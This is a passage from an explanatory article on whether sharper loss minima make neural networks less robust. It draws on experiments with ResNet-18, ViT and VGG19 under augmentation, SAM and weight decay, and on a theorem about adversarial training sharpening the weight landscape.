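Every regularised version was significantly sharper by all three measures, and all except the one with only weight decay were more accurate on corrupted images. The effect size was almost always 1, the maximum, which in this test means that all ten pairs of networks differed in the same direction, not that the difference was large.

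The result shows that a sharp minimum doesn't always mean a fragile network. But the fourth column suggests that the regularised networks are better classifiers in general rather than especially robust ones. Augmentation added 16.6 points on clean images and 10.1 on corrupted ones, so the augmented networks lost more accuracy to corruption than the unaugmented ones. SAM improved accuracy on both kinds of image by nearly the same amount.

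Pre-trained ResNet-18s fine-tuned on the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset are the better example of networks that are both sharp and robust. Augmentation raised their accuracy by 0.5 points on clean images and 6.1 points on corrupted ones, while the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of sharpness, rose 54-fold. Augmentation trains a network on altered images, so it could cause this improvement regardless of its effect on the loss landscape.

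### How much the result depends on the comparison

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with other batch sizes and learning rates. For ResNet-18, this gives four unregularised networks to compare with their augmented counterparts.

| Batch size, learning rate | Curvature, unregularised | Corrupted images, unregularised | Curvature, augmented | Corrupted images, augmented |
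| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256, 0.001 | 34.6 | 58.6% | 2,903 | 68.8% |
| 128, 0.001 | 27.9 | 63.0% | 3,735 | 71.5% |
| 256, 0.01 | 16.6 | 70.8% | 1,605 | 72.9% |
| 128, 0.01 | 8.8 | 72.0% | 2,865 | 72.6% |

Across training settings, the flatter unregularised networks were consistently more robust, but across the regularisation methods within each row, the sharper network was more robust. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe such reversals as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

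Augmentation also helped much less when the unregularised network was already good. In the last row of the table, augmentation increased the curvature 326-fold and accuracy on corrupted images by 0.6 points.

The other architectures and datasets include several exceptions. Each row below compares a regularised network with its unregularised partner.

| Network, data and method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Curvature multiplied by |
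| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, CIFAR-100, augmentation and SAM | +21.4 | +14.3 | 159 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, augmentation | +11.4 | +9.3 | 111 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, SAM | −1.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100, SAM | −1.4 | −1.1 | 8.0 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, augmentation, batch 256, rate 0.01 | +4.5 | 0.0 | 491 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, weight decay, batch 128, rate 0.01 | −3.4 | −5.0 | 457 |

Sharpness could increase several hundredfold while robustness improved, worsened or stayed the same. A GPT-2-style network that classified names by country also became sharper with regularisation, but no corruption benchmark exists for that task.

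Some networks were both flatter and more robust. With a very small SAM radius of 0.0025, ResNet-18's curvature on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.6 to 22.3 and its accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.5 points. At a radius of 0.25, the curvature was 4,876, but accuracy on corrupted images was 68.5%, the highest of the radii tested. At 0.5, the curvature was similar, at 4,156, but accuracy dropped to 52.8%. That network had failed to learn the task, classifying only about 64% of its training images correctly.

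Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite a VGG19 on TinyImageNet as a case that favors flatness, because SAM improved the network without significantly increasing its sharpness. However, they tested only for increases, and the SAM networks were slightly sharper on average than the unregularised ones. The case shows that robustness can improve without a significant increase in sharpness, but it doesn't show that flatter networks are more robust.

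### Moving two classes closer together

A small experiment shows more directly how the decision boundary affects sharpness. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate 100 points on two concentric circles, one class on each circle. They increased the inner circle's radius in steps from 0 to 0.9 times that of the outer one and trained 100 networks at each step. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, but sharpness, measured by both last-layer curvature and the Fisher–Rao norm, rose as the circles got closer.

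Networks that had memorised random labels were also sharp, with far higher last-layer curvature. However, high sharpness can also arise just because the true classes are close together.

These networks all had perfect test accuracy but weren't necessarily equally robust. If the outer circle has radius 1 and the inner one 0.9, points of different classes can be as little as 0.1 apart, and no classifier can keep its boundary more than 0.05 from both. If the inner circle is shrunk to a point, the boundary can be 0.5 from all the data. The sharper networks therefore had less room for input noise, as the geometric explanation would predict. But the data imposed this limit, so the experiment doesn't show that a flatter network would have been more robust on the same data.

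Training time may also have contributed. All networks in this experiment trained for 300 passes through the data. A network needs steeper outputs to reach the same margin when the classes are closer together, so the networks trained on closer classes may have finished with smaller margins and less confidence. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from a direct effect of the boundary's position.

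### Why adversarial training can sharpen the weight landscape

Adversarial training makes networks more robust to input changes, but it can also make the loss sharper with respect to the weights. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) proves that it does so for a linear two-class model under certain assumptions.

Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and the margin $y\,w\cdot x$. The most harmful input change of length $\varepsilon$ points directly against the weights and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The margin under attack is therefore

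$$a = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|$$

and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-a})$. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives the Hessian for one example:

$$q\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\left(I - \frac{ww^T}{\|w\|^2}\right) + q(1-q)\,\nabla a\,\nabla a^T$$

The first term exists only because of the attack, and it adds curvature $q\varepsilon/\|w\|$ in every direction perpendicular to the weights. For the same $q$ and weight norm, a stronger attack makes this term larger.

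The theorem assumes that the gradient is zero for each data point separately. Then $\nabla a = 0$, so $yx = \varepsilon w/\|w\|$. All data points must therefore be the same vector apart from the sign of their label, and the attack must move each of them exactly to the decision boundary, where $q = 1/2$ and the curvature is $\varepsilon/(2\|w\|)$. Yamada and colleagues also assume that networks trained with weak and strong attacks have about the same weight norm.

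Without the first assumption, adversarial training does not necessarily end in a sharp minimum. If every example lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, scaling up the weights increases all margins under attack. As the weights grow, $q$ and the curvature both approach zero. Sharpening is more likely when the attack is strong enough to leave many predictions uncertain.

Yamada and colleagues also prove that random input noise during training sharpens the landscape much less. Under their assumption, a model trained with random noise becomes completely confident, and its curvature goes to zero. The two theorems therefore differ partly because one describes a confident model and the other an uncertain one. In experiments, stronger attacks during training also produced a sharper landscape in ResNet-18, where these assumptions do not hold.

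This theory is compatible with the results of Stutz and colleagues, who found that among adversarially trained networks, the flatter ones were usually more robust. Networks trained without attacks can be flatter than any of these and still fail under attack.

### Confidence, weight scale and task difficulty

Lower confidence could explain much of the extra sharpness that Mason-Williams and colleagues found in augmented networks. Their unregularised ResNet-18s fitted all CIFAR-10 training images, with a training loss of about 0.0001, while the augmented networks reached about 99% accuracy on their training data. Each mistake has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the augmented networks' training loss was at least about 0.007, or 70 times as high. Prediction uncertainty is a multiplicative factor in last-layer curvature. If that uncertainty rose in proportion to the loss, it would account for most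 of the 84-fold increase in curvature.

The Fisher–Rao norm has a similar weakness. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, each example contributes in proportion to the size of its margin times the probability of the wrong class:

| Margin | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0005 |
| −10 | 10.0 |

The contribution is therefore tiny for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident mistake.

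This probably explains an odd result from another of their experiments. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with some or all labels randomised, then measured sharpness on the original data with the correct labels. Randomising all the labels, rather than none, multiplied the Fisher–Rao norm by about 9,100 but the last-layer curvature by only 1.4. A network that has memorised wrong labels makes confident mistakes on the original data, which inflates the Fisher–Rao norm. The last-layer curvature doesn't depend on the correct label, so it hardly changes. Random labels led to sharper minima by both measures, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on which measure is used.

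Comparing networks at equal training loss would reduce the influence of confidence. Mason-Williams and colleagues did this on a simpler task, training a small network to learn standard two-variable functions from the optimisation literature. At a training loss of 300, networks that learned the Rosenbrock and Beale functions had a sharpness between 20 and 50, compared with 5 to 10 for networks that learned three other functions. Networks that learned the bowl-shaped Sphere function were among the flattest. They conclude that sharpness reflects the difficulty of the function.

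A simpler explanation is the scale of the outputs. Over the input range used, the Rosenbrock function reaches about 24,800 and the Sphere function only 24.5. With squared error, a network with larger outputs tends to have higher curvature. A loss of 300 is also not comparable between the two functions, because a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 93 on the Sphere function.

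Task difficulty could still matter for other reasons. Bae and Jeong saw steeper landscapes with mixed labels, and the concentric circles show that closer classes can also steepen the landscape. A correlation between sharpness and noise tolerance across different tasks might therefore reflect differences between the tasks rather than the networks. Comparing networks on the same task avoids this problem, but regularisation can make even the same task harder, as when augmentation makes a network fit many altered versions of each image.

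Weight scale is another confounder, because weight decay shrinks the weights, which alone can raise the average loss change over a fixed distance. Measures that correct for weight scale can still disagree with plots of the loss surface. Filter-normalised plots often showed wider basins for the regularised networks even though the last-layer curvature and the Fisher–Rao norm had risen, a change that random slices of the surface can miss.
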